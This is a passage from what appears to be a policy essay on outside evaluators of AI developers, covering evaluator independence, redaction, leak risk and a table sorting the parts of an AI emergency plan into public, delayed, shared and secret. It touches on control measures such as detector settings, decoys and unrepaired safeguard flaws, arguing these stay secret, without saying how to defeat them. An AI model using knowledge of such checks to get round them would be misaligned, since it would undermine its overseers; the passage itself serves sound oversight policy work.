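But the bank comparison makes evaluators look more independent and powerful than they are. Bank examiners work for a public authority, the bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order changes. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can only advise. An evaluator that expects to need access again also has a reason to soften its criticism, whatever its contract permits. The same few organisations serve several companies, which saves time and spreads experience but leaves the public dependent on the judgement of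 a few people. Some of these weaknesses would shrink if the law gave evaluators a right of entry, as Illinois will do for its auditors in 2028, and if a public body chose them.

The right to redact needs limits too. METR was right to insist, for its later assessment of Anthropic, on being free to disclose redactions, because readers can discount a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence only if they know the evidence was hidden. Requests for delay should have an end date, as embargoes on software flaws do. A company might reasonably ask for two weeks to fix a weakness, but a delay until after a share sale or a model's release would defeat the purpose of disclosure.

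Every additional reader also makes a leak a little more likely. Six evaluators add very little to that risk when hundreds of employees already know the secret, so it is a weak reason to refuse evaluators a company's safety evidence. The risk is a stronger reason to withhold passwords or details of an unrepaired flaw, because evaluators rarely need either. For example, they can watch a company shut down a test run without being able to shut it down themselves.

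Evaluators have mostly examined models and claims about risk, but emergency protocols would be at least as suitable for evaluation. An outsider could read the whole plan, call the phone numbers in it, ask the named staff whether they know their roles, and publish a verdict of a few sentences. This would let the public know whether the plan works while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

The sorting below applies these arguments to the layers of a plan and splits some layers whose parts need different treatment. The times are judgements about how long each reason can justify confidentiality, and a real plan would have to adjust them.

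| Part of the plan | Treatment | Who can see it meanwhile | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public, unless the news could itself cause the emergency | Everyone | From the start |
| Triggers | Public | Everyone | From the start, with changes announced before they take effect |
| Test questions behind a trigger | Shared with reviewers | Outside testers, but not the developer | Until the testers replace them |
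| Responses | Public | Everyone | From the start |
| Who decides | Public as to offices and powers | Everyone | From the start |
| Exercise scenarios | Delayed | The organisers | Until the exercise ends |
| News that a trigger has been met | Delayed | Regulators and reviewers, at once | Days |
| Evidence that it has been met | Shared with reviewers, with a public summary | Regulators and reviewers | About a year, unless the company justifies longer |
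| Unrepaired flaws in safeguards | Delayed | Whoever can repair them, and reviewers in outline | Until the repair, a fixed deadline or the first known attack |
| Detector settings, decoys, passwords and private phone numbers | Secret | Staff who need them | As long as they are in use |
| Intelligence sources | Secret | Cleared officials and legislators | As long as they are in use |
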